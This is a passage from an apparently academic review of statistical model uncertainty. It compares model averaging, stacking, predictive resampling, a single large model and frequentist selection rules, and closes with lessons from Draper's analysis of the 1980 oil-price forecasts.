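Continuous model expansion, which Yao and colleagues prefer where it is feasible, also requires only one model. The analyst makes that model large enough to contain the alternatives, as Box and Tiao did with their error distributions, and so does not have to choose between models or weight them.

In the example, M1 contains M0 as the case of a zero mean, so the large-model answer is to use M1 at every sample size. At n = 20 with an observed average of 0.3, M1 forecasts 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.22. Averaging the two models pulls the forecast towards 0 because M0 is included, giving 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.19. The M1 forecast is closer to the true mean than the averaged forecast if that mean is 0.3, and further from it if the mean is 0.

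Draper's comment on the tutorial gives some evidence for using a single large model. He fitted the body-fat regression with all 13 predictors to 142 of the 251 cases and formed 90% forecast intervals for the others. These intervals contained 86% of the new outcomes, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Coverage was better than with any of the standard selection methods that Hoeting and colleagues had tried, though not better than with model averaging. In a simulation with ten times as many cases of the same kind, coverage was 89%. In this problem, one model was almost enough at about 11 observations per predictor and enough for practical purposes at about 110.

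But Draper also points out that "full model" is an unclear idea once analysts can add squares and products of the predictors. His 1995 argument extends this point to the space of all possible models, which grows too fast with n for data alone to determine the structure. For ten yes-or-no observations, that space has 1,023 dimensions, and the usual assumption of independent trials with a common probability reduces them to one.

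A prior that covers every possible model equally can prevent any learning. Suppose a forecaster gives equal prior weight to every possible way of assigning probabilities to the 2,048 sequences of eleven coin tosses. By symmetry, the average probability of each sequence is 1/2,048. Ten heads followed by a head is then as probable as ten heads followed by a tail, so the forecast after ten heads is still 50/50. The same would hold after a thousand heads. A forecaster who instead assumed independent tosses with one unknown probability of heads, and gave every value of it equal prior weight, would forecast another head after ten heads with probability 11/12.

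Learning thus depends on excluding most of the space of models in advance. Draper concludes that an analyst should start with one plausible structure and expand it in directions the context suggests, because a single structure is too narrow and the whole space is too wide. Kass and Raftery add that expansion deals well with doubts about a specific assumption, such as normal errors, but not with the uncertainty that comes from searching through many models, as when choosing predictors.

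### Stacking

Stacking keeps the separate models but gives up the idea that their weights are probabilities of being true. Yao and colleagues choose the weights that would have forecast the data best. For each observation yᵢ, they work out the probability that each model gives to it when fitted to all the other observations, written p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ). The weights wₖ, which are non-negative and sum to 1, are those that maximise

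(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ).

Fitting every model n times would be slow, so Yao and colleagues approximate the result from a single fit.

These weights need not settle on one model, even in large samples. The formula is an average over observations, so as n grows it approaches a fixed function of the weights, and the weights approach the point where that function is highest. That point is a mixture if a mixture of models forecasts best. Posterior odds instead multiply the evidence from every observation, so even a tiny average advantage for one model eventually becomes overwhelming.

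The two coin models, which put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8, show the difference. A mixture with weight w on the 0.8 model forecasts heads with probability 0.2 + 0.6w, and the formula is highest when this forecast equals the observed share of heads. If a fair coin lands heads 55 times in 100 tosses, the best w is 0.58 and the forecast is 0.55, whereas the posterior odds for the 0.8 model are about a million to one. Over repeated samples, the best w varies around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.08 at 100 tosses and 0.008 at 10,000.

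If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the stacking weights settle on the 0.8 model, but slowly. The 0.2 model still has an average weight of about 2.7% after 100 tosses and 0.27% after 10,000, whereas the posterior odds against the 0.2 model are typically about 10³⁶ to 1 after 100 tosses. Stacking therefore uses data inefficiently when the true model is on the list. If the listed models come to make the same forecasts, as M0 and M1 do when the true mean is 0, the stacking formula hardly depends on the weights, so they may never settle.

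The variance identity is also easy to misread here. For the next toss of a fair coin, equal weights give a within-model variance of 0.16 and a between-model variance of 0.09. The total, 0.25, is correct, but 0.09 does not measure the forecaster's uncertainty about the long-run share of heads. After 10,000 tosses the stacked forecast is typically within about 0.005 of the true share, while the between-model standard deviation is still 0.3. Under stacking, a large between-model variance at large n can mean that a mixture describes the data better than either model.

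Yao and colleagues concede that a mixture of models cannot reproduce a true distribution that arises in another way, such as a convolution (the distribution of a sum), and *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) repeats the point. If two effects add up and each model captures only one, the outcome centres on the sum of the effects. Neither model may put much probability there, and no choice of weights can correct this.

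Stacking also relies only on data like those already observed, so it cannot show which O-ring curve is right at 31°F or that an instrument reads 0.1 too high.

### Predictive resampling

Shirvaikar, Walker and Holmes (2024), in *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty*, start from a different idea. If the forecaster could observe the whole population, a suitable criterion would identify the best model and there would be nothing left to be uncertain about. Model uncertainty therefore comes from the missing observations. They fill these in by simulation:

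1. Use the data so far to choose the best model by a criterion such as BIC, and estimate its parameters.
2. Simulate the next observation from that model and add it to the data.
3. Repeat until the dataset is so large that the choice of model no longer changes, and record the final model.
4. Run the whole process many times. The share of runs that end with a given model is that model's probability.

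With complete data there is nothing to simulate, so every run ends with the same model. That model has probability 1 by construction, whether or not it is true.

The criterion has to be consistent, meaning that it is sure to choose the correct model eventually if that model is on the list. BIC is consistent, but Akaike's criterion (AIC) and leave-one-out cross-validation aren't.

In one demonstration, Shirvaikar and colleagues drew 100 measurements with a variance of 1 and got an average of 0.066. They compared a mean of 0 with alternative means between −0.3 and 0.3, adding 2,500 simulated measurements in each of 1,000 runs. The original data favour a mean of 0 over a mean of 0.3 by about 12 to 1.

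The result can be approximated by hand. In about one run in 12, the simulated data at some point make the evidence for the two models equal. Such a run is then equally likely to end with either model, so the alternative gets a probability of about 4%. Bayes' theorem with equal prior probabilities gives 7.4%. Resampling gives the alternative a lower probability because it draws each simulated observation from the current favourite, as if that model were known to be right.

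Shirvaikar and colleagues point out that drawing each new observation from the averaged forecast instead would reproduce the ordinary posterior probabilities, provided the models can be distinguished using data. Their own version avoids choosing priors for the models and parameters, which removes the sensitivity to the width of a prior, but it still needs a penalty for larger models. Hoeting and colleagues note that BIC corresponds to a prior containing about as much information as one observation, so in this respect resampling with BIC replaces the analyst's prior with a standard one.

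The more serious objection is that the missing data are simulated from the listed models. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, the 0.8 model is the favourite, so each simulated toss lands heads with probability 0.8, and fewer than one run in a million ends with the 0.2 model. Further real tosses would soon show that both models are wrong, but the simulated tosses never do.

For regressions, the method repeats the observed predictor values and simulates only new outcomes. With the shuttle data, it would add thousands of flights in warm weather and none at 31°F.

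### The answers compared

The coin models have no parameters to estimate, so they allow a direct comparison at small n, at large n and when neither model is true. The table shows the forecast of the long-run share of heads, plus or minus the standard deviation calculated from the variance identity. The large model allows any probability of heads, with a uniform prior on that probability.

| Method | 2 heads in 3 tosses, true share 0.8 | 80 heads in 100 tosses, true share 0.8 | 55 heads in 100 tosses, true share 0.5 |
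|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 0.80 ± 0.00 |
| Best single model | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 0.80 ± 0.00 |
| One large model | 0.60 ± 0.20 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| Stacking | 0.67 ± 0.25 | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.30 |
| Predictive resampling | 0.73 ± 0.20 | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 0.80 ± 0.00 |

With two models, the best single model is the more probable one. Occam's window gives the same figures as averaging. It keeps both models after three tosses, when the odds are 4 to 1, and only the 0.8 model in the other two columns.

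After three tosses, every method except selecting a single model gives a standard deviation between 0.20 and 0.25, so the choice among these methods matters much less than avoiding selection.

After 100 tosses with the true model on the list, the methods agree closely. The large model still has a standard deviation of 0.04 because it does not use the information that the share must be either 0.2 or 0.8. If that information is right, the large model's estimates are less accurate on average at every sample size.

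When neither listed model is true, averaging, selection and resampling all give a forecast that is wrong by 0.3, with no uncertainty. Stacking gives a good forecast, but its spread is six times what the data justify. The large model gets both the forecast and the spread about right, but only because it contains the true share of 0.5.

The large model would also be overconfident if the tosses were not independent. If a clerk had recorded every toss twice, the 100 records would represent only 50 tosses. The standard deviation of the share of heads across samples would then be 0.07, but the large model would still give 0.05.

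## When one model is enough: frequentist answers

Frequentist statisticians judge a procedure by how well it would do over many samples drawn from the same fixed truth, whereas Bayesians start from the probabilities of the models. By the frequentist standard, one model is enough if its forecasts are about as accurate as those from any alternative, and if the 95% intervals that analysts report after choosing it contain the true value about 95% of the time.

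### The cost of ignoring the search

Analysts often use the data to choose a model, then calculate its standard errors as if they had known the model beforehand. In Adams's simulation, such searches made pure noise look highly significant using only ordinary steps: deleting outliers, selecting predictors, and transforming the predictors and the outcome. Draper found it disquieting that some of the worst strategies resembled standard textbook advice.

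Much of the effect comes from testing many predictors. If 30 independent predictors have no effect and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. An analyst who then reports only the model with that predictor presents the largest of 30 random fluctuations as if it were the only one tested.

Draper cites Chatfield for the same danger in time series work, where forecasters routinely use one set of data to identify a model, fit it and forecast with it. Schomaker and Heumann (2018), in *When and when not to use optimal model averaging*, group Chatfield's 1995 paper with other work that proposed model averaging as the remedy. They simulated samples of 500 observations with ten correlated predictors, seven of which affected the outcome. The smallest real effect was 0.5, about 1.3 times its standard error in the regression with all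 ten predictors. After stepwise selection, the reported standard error of this coefficient averaged 0.18, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.44. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 44% of samples, compared with 94% and 95% for the two largest effects, both of size 3.

Selection also distorts the estimates of coefficients that stay in the model. Leeb and Pötscher (2005) studied a regression in which the analyst always keeps one predictor and lets the data decide about a second. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.7, each has a variance of 1, the noise variance is 1 and the second predictor has a true coefficient of 0.03. With 10,000 observations, an analyst who uses BIC drops the second predictor in about 81% of samples. Dropping it biases the estimate of the first coefficient by 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021, or 2.1 standard errors. In the samples where it is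 dropped, the 95% interval for the first coefficient contains the true value only 44% of the time.

### Selecting for prediction or for truth

Two common criteria embody different aims. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) estimates how well a model will predict new data. A useless parameter still raises the log likelihood of the data at hand by about 1/2 on average, because its estimate fits some of the noise. The same error in the estimate lowers the log likelihood of new data by about 1/2. The fit to the data therefore overstates the fit to new data by about 1 per parameter, and for k parameters AIC corrects for this:

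AIC = −2 log L̂ + 2k.

BIC has k log n in place of 2k.

M0 fixes the mean μ at 0, and M1 estimates it. Fixing the mean at 0 gives a squared error of μ², and estimating it gives 1/n on average, so estimating is better if μ² exceeds 1/n, the noise level here. The forecaster knows only the observed average ȳ, whose square exceeds μ² by 1/n on average. Subtracting that excess from ȳ² gives the rule to estimate the mean if ȳ² is above 2/n, which is exactly AIC's rule. BIC requires ȳ² to exceed (log n)/n, which is 4.6/n at 100 observations and 9.2/n at 10,000.

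If the true mean is 0, AIC still selects M1 in 16% of samples, whatever the sample size. BIC selects it in 3.2% of samples at n = 100 and in 0.24% at n = 10,000. BIC is therefore consistent, unlike AIC. AIC has the advantage when the truth needs infinitely many terms, so that no model on the list is true. *From Model Selection to Model Averaging* (Xu and Zhang, 2022) summarises the classical results for that setting, where the error after selection by AIC approaches that of the best model on the list, but the error after selection by BIC does not.

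The next table gives the mean squared error of the estimate of μ after selection, as a multiple of 1/n. An analyst who always estimates the mean has an error of 1 on this scale.

| n | BIC, true mean 0 | BIC, least favourable mean | That mean | AIC, true mean 0 | AIC, least favourable mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 1.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 5.2 | 0.029 | 0.57 | 1.65 |
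| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 7.7 | 0.0034 | 0.57 | 1.65 |

BIC does far better than AIC when the mean is exactly 0, but increasingly badly when the mean is small but not 0. Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that this trade-off is unavoidable. For any consistent selection rule, such as BIC, the worst error over all possible means, multiplied by n, grows without limit, while for AIC it stays bounded. The theorem extends to Bayesian model averaging with subjectively chosen priors.

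Casella and Consonni (2018), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, consider the conflict artificial. Yang's proof uses means that shrink towards 0 more slowly than 1/√n but stay below the consistent rule's threshold, for instance at half of it. In principle a test could distinguish such means from 0 almost perfectly, and the same rule works well for means a fixed percentage above the threshold. Casella and Consonni consider only means of order 1/√n meaningful for comparing tests, and for those means the error of a consistent rule, multiplied by n, stays finite.

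Casella and Consonni's argument narrows the set of troublesome means, but the set still matters. A test with a threshold low enough to detect Yang's means has its own troublesome means just below that threshold. Casella and Consonni's calculation also gives an error that is finite, in units of 1/n, but not always small. For a mean of r/√n, this error approaches r², which is 4 for r = 2 and 9 for r = 3. At n = 10,000, BIC does badly for means from a little above 0.01 to about 0.05. A forecaster cannot know in advance that the true mean lies outside this range.

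### Why a large sample does not rescue selection

Any fixed effect becomes easy to detect with enough data, but at every sample size n, effects of around 1/√n are hard to detect. Suppose the forecaster knows that the mean is either 0 or 2/√n, and wants equal chances of error in each case. The best possible rule picks whichever value is closer to the sample mean, and it errs 16% of the time in either case. The error rate is the same for a mean of 0.2 with 100 observations and for a mean of 0.002 with a million. Hjort and Claeskens (2003) built their theory of averaged estimates around such effects, and Leeb and Pötscher concluded from them that analysts cannot ignore the influence of model selection, even when the sample is large and the selection rule is consistent.

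Although real effects do not shrink as data accumulate, researchers collect large samples partly to study small effects. A regression with many predictors is also likely to have coefficients of many sizes, some of them near the noise level at any n.

Consistent selection makes intervals for effects of order 1/√n less reliable as n grows. Suppose the true mean is 2/√n and the analyst reports M1's 95% interval if BIC favours M1, and exactly 0 otherwise. The reported interval or value includes the true mean in 42% of samples at n = 100, 13% at n = 10,000 and 2% at n = 1,000,000. With AIC it does so in 70% of samples at every n, and without selection in 95%. When BIC does select M1, the estimate is too large on average. At n = 10,000, where the true mean is 0.02, BIC selects M1 in 15% of samples, and the estimate in those samples averages 0.036.

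Averaging over the two models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose 10,000 observations have an average of 0.02, which is two standard errors from 0. The Bayes factor for M1 is e²/100, or 0.074, so M1 has a posterior probability of 0.069. The averaged estimate is 0.0014. Its variance is 0.0000069 within models and 0.0000256 between them, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0057. The observed average of 0.02 is therefore 3.3 standard deviations from the averaged estimate. M1 alone gives an estimate of 0.02, plus or minus 0.02 (two standard errors).

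Part of this discrepancy comes from summarising the averaged distribution by a standard deviation. The distribution has 93% of its probability at exactly 0 and the rest in a bell curve around 0.02. The interval between its 2.5% and 97.5% points runs from 0 to 0.0235, so it contains 0.02. But when the true mean is 0.02, intervals calculated this way contain it in only about 54% of samples, and intervals of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the averaged estimate contain it in about 36%.

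The Bayesian reply is that these samples all come from a true mean of 0.02, and means near that size are rare under the prior. The prior puts half its probability on exactly 0 and spreads the other half over a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so means between 0.01 and 0.04 in absolute value have a total prior probability of about 1.2%. If the means of many problems followed this prior, the true mean would be 0 in 93% of the cases with 10,000 observations and an average of 0.02, and averaging would be right about those cases as a group.

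A forecaster who expects small effects should choose a different prior for M1. With a prior standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 1, M1's posterior probability becomes 0.69, and the averaged estimate is 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The observed average is then less than one standard deviation from this estimate. This reply is sound, but it makes the answer at n = 10,000 depend heavily on the prior. Frequentists want intervals that are valid whether or not the prior describes the problem well.

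### Reporting the full model alone

The simplest way to obtain such intervals is to always use M1, without selecting a model, as in the Bayesian large-model answer. The squared error is then 1/n, and the 95% intervals contain the mean 95% of the time, whatever the mean is.

Hjort and Claeskens proposed a corrected interval for averaged estimates, but Wang and Zhou later showed that in large samples it is equivalent to the ordinary interval from the full model, so it is no shorter. The two-model example suggests why. If M1 has weight w, the averaged estimate is wȳ, so averaging pulls the estimate towards 0 by (1 − w)ȳ. Estimating this pull from the data and adding it back gives ȳ, the estimate from M1 alone.

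Schomaker and Heumann's simulation supports using the full model for intervals. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for three of the seven real effects and the mean squared error of the fitted values.

| Method | Effect of 0.5 | Effect of 1 | Effect of 3 | Error of fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.21 |
| Selection with AIC | 44% | 86% | 94% | 1.26 |
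| Averaging with AIC weights | 79% | 87% | 95% | 1.20 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 44% | 73% | 93% | 1.53 |
| Mallows averaging | 60% | 90% | 97% | 1.21 |

The weights in the third row are proportional to e^(−AIC/2). Mallows averaging, which Hansen introduced in 2007, chooses the weights that minimise an estimate of the squared forecast error. Its coverage is poor here partly because its models added the predictors in a fixed order, and the predictor with an effect of 0.5 came near the end. When Schomaker and Heumann used all possible subsets of the predictors and resampled the data to form the intervals, coverage for that effect rose from 60% to 88%. They argue that such methods are meant for forecasting and were never meant to produce honest intervals.

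The figures for Bayesian model averaging come from software that leaves out improbable models, and Schomaker and Heumann built its intervals as if the averaged estimate followed a normal distribution. Both choices may lower the intervals' coverage. Model averaging also had a clear advantage for predictors with no effect. For two of them, its estimates had standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.15, against 0.44 and 0.43 for the full model.

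The full model protects only against the effects of selection. If it cannot represent the true relationship, its intervals can be as wrong as any others. In a second simulation, the outcome depended on the square of one predictor and the product of two others, but the full model contained only straight-line effects. The average squared forecast error was 22.4 for the full model, 22.3 for selection with AIC, 22.4 for Bayesian averaging and 31.7 for averaging with AIC weights. Noise accounted for about 20.1 of each figure. A combination of methods that included curves and products reduced the error to 21.1, a much larger improvement on the full model than selection with AIC or Bayesian averaging achieved.

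The other weakness is poor accuracy when there are many predictors. Each estimated coefficient adds about one noise variance to the total squared error, so with 1,000 predictors and 10,000 observations the average squared error is about a tenth of the noise variance, even if most of the predictors hardly matter. The intervals keep their coverage, but they are wide, and the forecasts are less accurate than they could be. For forecasting, the relevant comparison is between the best selected model and the best average of models.

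### When averaging beats the best single model

Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, make this comparison for nested regressions that add predictors one at a time, in order of importance. They transform the predictors to be uncorrelated so they can treat each transformed coefficient θ separately. Let x = nθ²/σ² be the squared coefficient divided by the noise level σ²/n.

An average over the models multiplies the estimate of each coefficient by a factor γ, which is the total weight of the models that include it. The expected squared error, in units of the noise level, is

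(1 − γ)²x + γ².

The first term is the error from shrinking a real effect, and the second is the error from estimating it. Selection allows only γ = 0, with error x, or γ = 1, with error 1, so its lowest possible error is min(x, 1). Averaging also allows any value in between. The error is smallest at γ = x/(1 + x), where it also equals x/(1 + x).

The risks of selection and averaging differ most at x = 1, where they are 1 and 1/2. Averaging reduces the risk by 33% at x = 0.5 or x = 2, by 9% at x = 0.1 or x = 10, and by 1% at x = 100. A single model is therefore nearly as good as an average when every coefficient is either far above or far below the noise level. For a nested list of models with p predictors, averaging can reduce the total risk by at most (p − 1)/(2p), which is below 50% because every model includes the first predictor.

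How much averaging reduces the error at different sample sizes depends on how the coefficients decline along the list. Suppose the coefficients are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on indefinitely, and the noise variance is 1. Then x = n/j² for the j-th coefficient. The best single model keeps about √n predictors. In units of 1/n, these contribute about √n to its error and the omitted ones contribute about another √n, for a total of 2√n. The error from averaging, in the same units, is the sum of n/(n + j²) over all j, which is close to (π/2)√n. Averaging therefore reduces the error by a fraction close to 1 − π/4, or 21%, at every large n. At n = 10,000 the two errors are about 200 and 157. More data make both methods more accurate, but there are always some coefficients near the noise level. At n = 10,000 these are around the hundredth coefficient, and with more data they are further down the list.

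If the coefficients instead fall exponentially, as e^(−j), only a few are near the noise level at any sample size. The saving is about 9% at n = 10,000, 8% at a million and 3.5% at 10¹². It shrinks to zero only at the rate 1/log n, so one model can be enough in the limit but still fall slightly short at any realistic sample size.

Cui and Yang show that, for any pattern of decline in the coefficients, averaging's relative reduction in error persists as n grows if and only if coefficients near the noise level keep contributing a fixed share of the best selection's error. With 100 coefficients far above the noise level and 100 exactly at it, the best selection has an error of 200 and averaging has an error of about 150, a reduction of 25%. With 10,000 strong coefficients and the same 100 borderline ones, the reduction would be about 0.5%. Very weak effects also dilute the reduction, because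 leaving out a coefficient of x = 0.01 adds almost exactly as much error as averaging does.

Near-ties between models are a sign that averaging can help. In the example with coefficients 1/j and 10,000 observations, every model with between 73 and 136 predictors has an error within 5% of the best. Cui and Yang use such a range to derive a lower limit on how much averaging can reduce the error, which is about 11% here.

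A large gain from averaging can mean that the predictors are in a bad order. Suppose only one of 100 uncorrelated predictors has an effect, with x = 99, and the analyst puts it last. Every nested model then has a risk of at least 100. The model with only the first predictor has a risk of 100, with 1 from estimating its coefficient and 99 from omitting the real effect, and the model with all 100 predictors has the same risk. The best average has a risk of 50.5, which is nearly the largest possible reduction. If the useful predictor came first, the best single model and the best average would both have a risk of 1.

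### What estimating the weights costs

The best selection and the best average both assume that the analyst knows the coefficients. In practice, the analyst has to use the data to choose the cutoff or the weights. For a single coefficient with estimate θ̂, Mallows averaging gives the factor γ = 1 − σ²/(nθ̂²), or 0 if that is negative. The table compares its actual error with the ideal values, in units of the noise level.

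| x | Best selection | Best averaging | Selection with AIC | Averaging with estimated weights | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.64 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1 |

At x = 1, estimating the weight loses most of the gain that the ideal weight would give. At x = 4, both data-driven methods do worse than always estimating the coefficient. Averaging with an estimated weight still does better than AIC selection at the three smaller values of x, but slightly worse at x = 25, where selection almost always keeps the predictor.

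Estimating the weights adds proportionally less error when many neighbouring coefficients are of similar size, because an average of nested models can then use one weight for a whole block of coefficients and estimate it from all of them. Xu and Zhang review results by Hansen and others showing that the error with estimated weights approaches the error with the best weights. These results apply to large samples and to lists of models whose lowest error, measured in noise levels, also grows with the sample size.

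Cui and Yang propose a way to check whether averaging is worthwhile in a particular dataset. They estimate the errors of the best selection and the best average from the data, correcting for squared estimates being too large by one noise level, and report the proportional reduction in error from averaging. They also construct a confidence interval for the true reduction. In 500 simulated datasets per setting, the interval contained the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level. But in two of their five settings it stayed wide, and in one of these it covered nearly the whole possible range from 0 to 50%. The estimate can therefore be reasonably accurate even when the data cannot rule out either no reduction or a large one.

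Their application uses the prices of 53,576 diamonds and 24 nested regressions, which add attributes such as weight, cut and clarity one column at a time. They drew training samples of 500 to 25,000 diamonds, repeating the draws 500 times, and forecast the prices of a fixed set of other diamonds. The estimated benefit of averaging over selection fell steadily as the training sample grew. Mallows averaging had a lower average forecast error than selection at every sample size, but the difference was negligible by 25,000 observations. This is expected with a fixed list of 24 columns, because the noise level falls as the sample grows and fewer coefficients remain close to it.

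The 50% limit applies only to nested lists. *Non-nested least-squares model averaging* (Bosen Cui and Yang, 2026) extends the comparison to models that use different subsets of the predictors. In one example, there are L groups of r predictors, and all the groups carry overlapping information about the outcome. A single model uses one group and has to estimate r coefficients, so its error is of order r. Averaging over all the groups partly cancels their estimation errors and reduces the error to order 1 + r/L. With many large groups, the reduction can approach 100%.

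Using the larger list also adds error, because the analyst has to search among subsets whose number doubles with each predictor. Cui and Yang's method starts from one selected model, repeatedly adds, drops or replaces predictors, and re-estimates all the weights on held-out data after each step. They bound the extra error from this search by a constant times the smaller of two numbers: the number of predictors, and the number of rounds times the changes allowed per round times a logarithmic factor. The unit is the noise variance divided by the number of held-out observations. With 100 predictors and ten rounds of one change each, the second number is about 56, so the search could easily cancel a potential reduction in error of a few units. Holding out data also leaves fewer observations for fitting the models.

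The method had a lower average forecast error than all six selection methods on 26 of 32 real datasets. Much of that advantage came from datasets with many predictors. The strongest competitor was the LASSO, a regression that shrinks coefficients and sets some to 0. The median reduction in error relative to the LASSO was 0.5% on the 20 datasets with fewer predictors than observations and 7.5% on the other 12.

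## Reporting the uncertainty of a forecast

Model selection makes a forecast look more precise than it is. Averaging over models or keeping the full model protects against this, but only for the models and inputs the forecaster has written down. Much of the uncertainty about a real forecast comes from other sources, such as whether a war will interrupt supply. Anyone who publishes an interval has to decide which of these uncertainties to include. That decision mattered in the well-documented case of the 1980 oil-price forecasts.

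### The oil price in 1986

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices up to 2020. They ran ten econometric models under each of 12 scenarios, which varied inputs such as economic growth, demand for oil and OPEC's production capacity. *EMF 6 World Oil* (1982) calls the reference scenario a "plausible median case" and warns readers not to treat its results as a forecast. It also concludes that most of the uncertainty was about how fast prices would rise, not whether they would.

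Draper reports that, under the reference scenario, the ten models' oil price forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, and their spread implied a 90% interval of roughly $27 to $51. The actual price that year averaged about $13. Other forecasters had given similar figures, and governments and companies invested an estimated $500 billion in the early 1980s based on such forecasts.

The $27–$51 band measured only how much the models disagreed when given the same inputs. It left out uncertainty about the inputs and the error each model would make even with the right ones. The group had also tried to limit the disagreement between models. Hoyler (1983), in *Forecasting Models for Energy Policymaking*, a study for the US Defense Department, notes that one purpose of the reference case was to bring the models as close together as possible on basic assumptions.

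Draper added both. His forecast for 1986 has a mean of $46, a median of $39 and a variance of 895, which he splits into three parts:

- 354 from differences between scenarios
- 363 from differences between models given the scenario
- 178 from prediction error given both the model and the scenario

If each pairing of a model with a scenario counts as a separate model, the first two parts are between-model variance and make up 80% of the total. The 90% interval runs from $20 to $92.

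Three of the inputs were Draper's own judgments. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 0.32 and each of the others 0.04 or 0.08, depending on how many unusual conditions it required. He weighted the ten models equally because the group had treated them even-handedly. Since the group had not estimated prediction error, he set its standard deviation at 25% of each forecast, after trying values from 5% to 30%. Across that range, prediction error's share of the total variance rises from 1% to 26%. Two other sets of scenario probabilities he tried would give the forecast a standard deviation of about $27 or $32, compared with $30 in his main analysis. He had not used price data to update any of these weights, so this forecast corresponds to n = 0 in the earlier examples.

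Working from Draper's figures, one can calculate how much each scenario contributes to the total variance:

| Scenario | Probability | Average forecast | Standard deviation across models | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.32 | $39 | $8 | 8% |
| Drop in OPEC production | 0.04 | $82 | $44 | 17% |
| Drop in OPEC production, and demand that responds little to price | 0.04 | $121 | $67 | 50% |
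| Optimistic | 0.04 | $29 | $5 | 2% |

The two scenarios in which OPEC production drops have a combined probability of 8% but contribute two-thirds of the variance, and the price rises sharply in both. The price actually collapsed, so most of the uncertainty that Draper added was on the wrong side. Adding only the 25% prediction error to the reference scenario would give a 90% interval of about $18 to $60 if the errors are normal. The other 11 scenarios raised the upper limit to $92 but did not reduce the lower limit.

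For the same reason, the standard deviation understates how surprising the outcome was. A price of $13 is only 1.1 standard deviations below the mean, and under a normal distribution the probability of a price that low or lower would be about 14%. But the 1st percentile of Draper's distribution is $14, so his analysis gave such a price a probability of less than 1%. Even under the optimistic scenario, the one most like what happened, the expected price was $29.

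Draper concludes that decision-makers who had seen his wider forecast would have hedged much more, and that all the information needed to produce it was available in 1980. He is right about the information, but the hedging might not have been the kind they needed. The wider forecast mainly adds a risk of very high prices, which strengthens the case for investments that pay off when oil is expensive.

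Huntington (1994), in *Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s*, found that most of the error in forecasts made in 1980 for prices up to 1986 came from assumptions about economic growth and non-OPEC oil supply. After 1986, how the models represented the response of demand to price became a particular problem. The early errors were thus mostly in inputs, and models that share a wrong input share the resulting error. Lynch (2019), in *Lessons of an Oil Market Analyst*, recalls that the vast majority of experts in 1980 thought prices would never decline.

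### What a report can contain

Draper recommends reporting at least the forecast distribution under each model and the probability of each model, so that readers can judge whether the combined result is sensible. The table above gives much of this information for the oil case. It shows that half the variance comes from one scenario with a probability of 0.04, so readers can consider whether they find that scenario credible.

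Showing each model's forecast also exposes absurd ones. David Spiegelhalter, who opened the discussion of Draper's paper, had found a regional health authority projecting about −12 cases of gonorrhoea per 100,000 people for 1995, with a range from −28 to 3. The calculation may have been correct given the straight line it assumed, but the model was plainly wrong, and an average over several models would have hidden this.

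Forecasters should explain where the model weights came from and how different weights would change the results. Andrew Grieve, another discussant, recommends presenting results as a function of the models' prior probabilities, because not everyone will consider the models equally likely. For a drug trial with four candidate models, he drew contours of the probability that the drug worked. Readers could see that they would need to be almost certain of one assumption before concluding that the effect was substantial.

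John Tukey pointed out that adding similar models to the list can narrow the forecast interval without adding any evidence. Suppose one acceptable model gives a wide interval and several others give narrow ones. With equal weights, the wide model gets 25% of the probability if there are three narrow models and 8% if there are twelve. Draper replied that near-duplicates should share the weight that one of them would have had. The report should therefore mention which models rest on the same assumptions. Tukey would have dropped the probabilities and taken the widest interval among the reasonable models.

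A variance split lets readers see which kind of uncertainty is larger, but they also need percentiles, as the oil case shows. Two forecasts with the same variance can give very different chances of a price collapse.

The split is also more useful if the report states what would reduce each part. More price data from before 1980 would have done little to show which scenario was coming, just as more warm-weather flights would have done little to show how O-rings behave at 31°F. But Draper points out that updating the probabilities each year with new prices would have moved weight from the reference scenario towards the optimistic one, narrowed the interval and brought the forecast for 1986 closer to $13. Knowing this would have helped anyone whose decision could wait until 1984.

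Finally, a report can include the forecaster's record. The consulting firm Data Resources, Inc. published one long-run path for oil prices in early 1981 and a much lower one in May 1983. According to Hoyler, the firm had changed its judgment about key inputs but not the structure of its models. A reader shown both paths would learn how far the firm's views could move in two years, which the width of an interval from either forecast would not reveal.

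### Testing on past data

Draper describes a way to obtain such a record without waiting for the future. The forecaster chooses several past dates, treats each as the present, predicts what came next, and notes the errors. The forecaster then adjusts the weights of the models until the forecast distributions match what happened.

For example, suppose a forecaster does this for 20 past years, each time giving a 90% interval for the following year, and 13 of the 20 intervals contain the actual value, for a measured coverage of 65%. If the true coverage were 90% and the errors were independent, coverage this low would occur in only about one in 400 such tests. If the errors are normal, intervals that contain 65% of outcomes need to be about 1.8 times as wide to contain 90%, so the forecaster can widen the next forecast's interval by that factor.

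The test is reliable only if the forecaster repeats the whole procedure at each date, including any search for a model, using only what was known at the time. Otherwise the selection effects described earlier will go unnoticed, since a model chosen using all 20 years of data will look accurate in each of them. Benedikt Pötscher objected that using data to set the prior weights also reuses the data, which Draper's approach was meant to avoid. Draper accepted that this is circular. Setting aside the most recent years for a final check reduces the problem but shortens the record.

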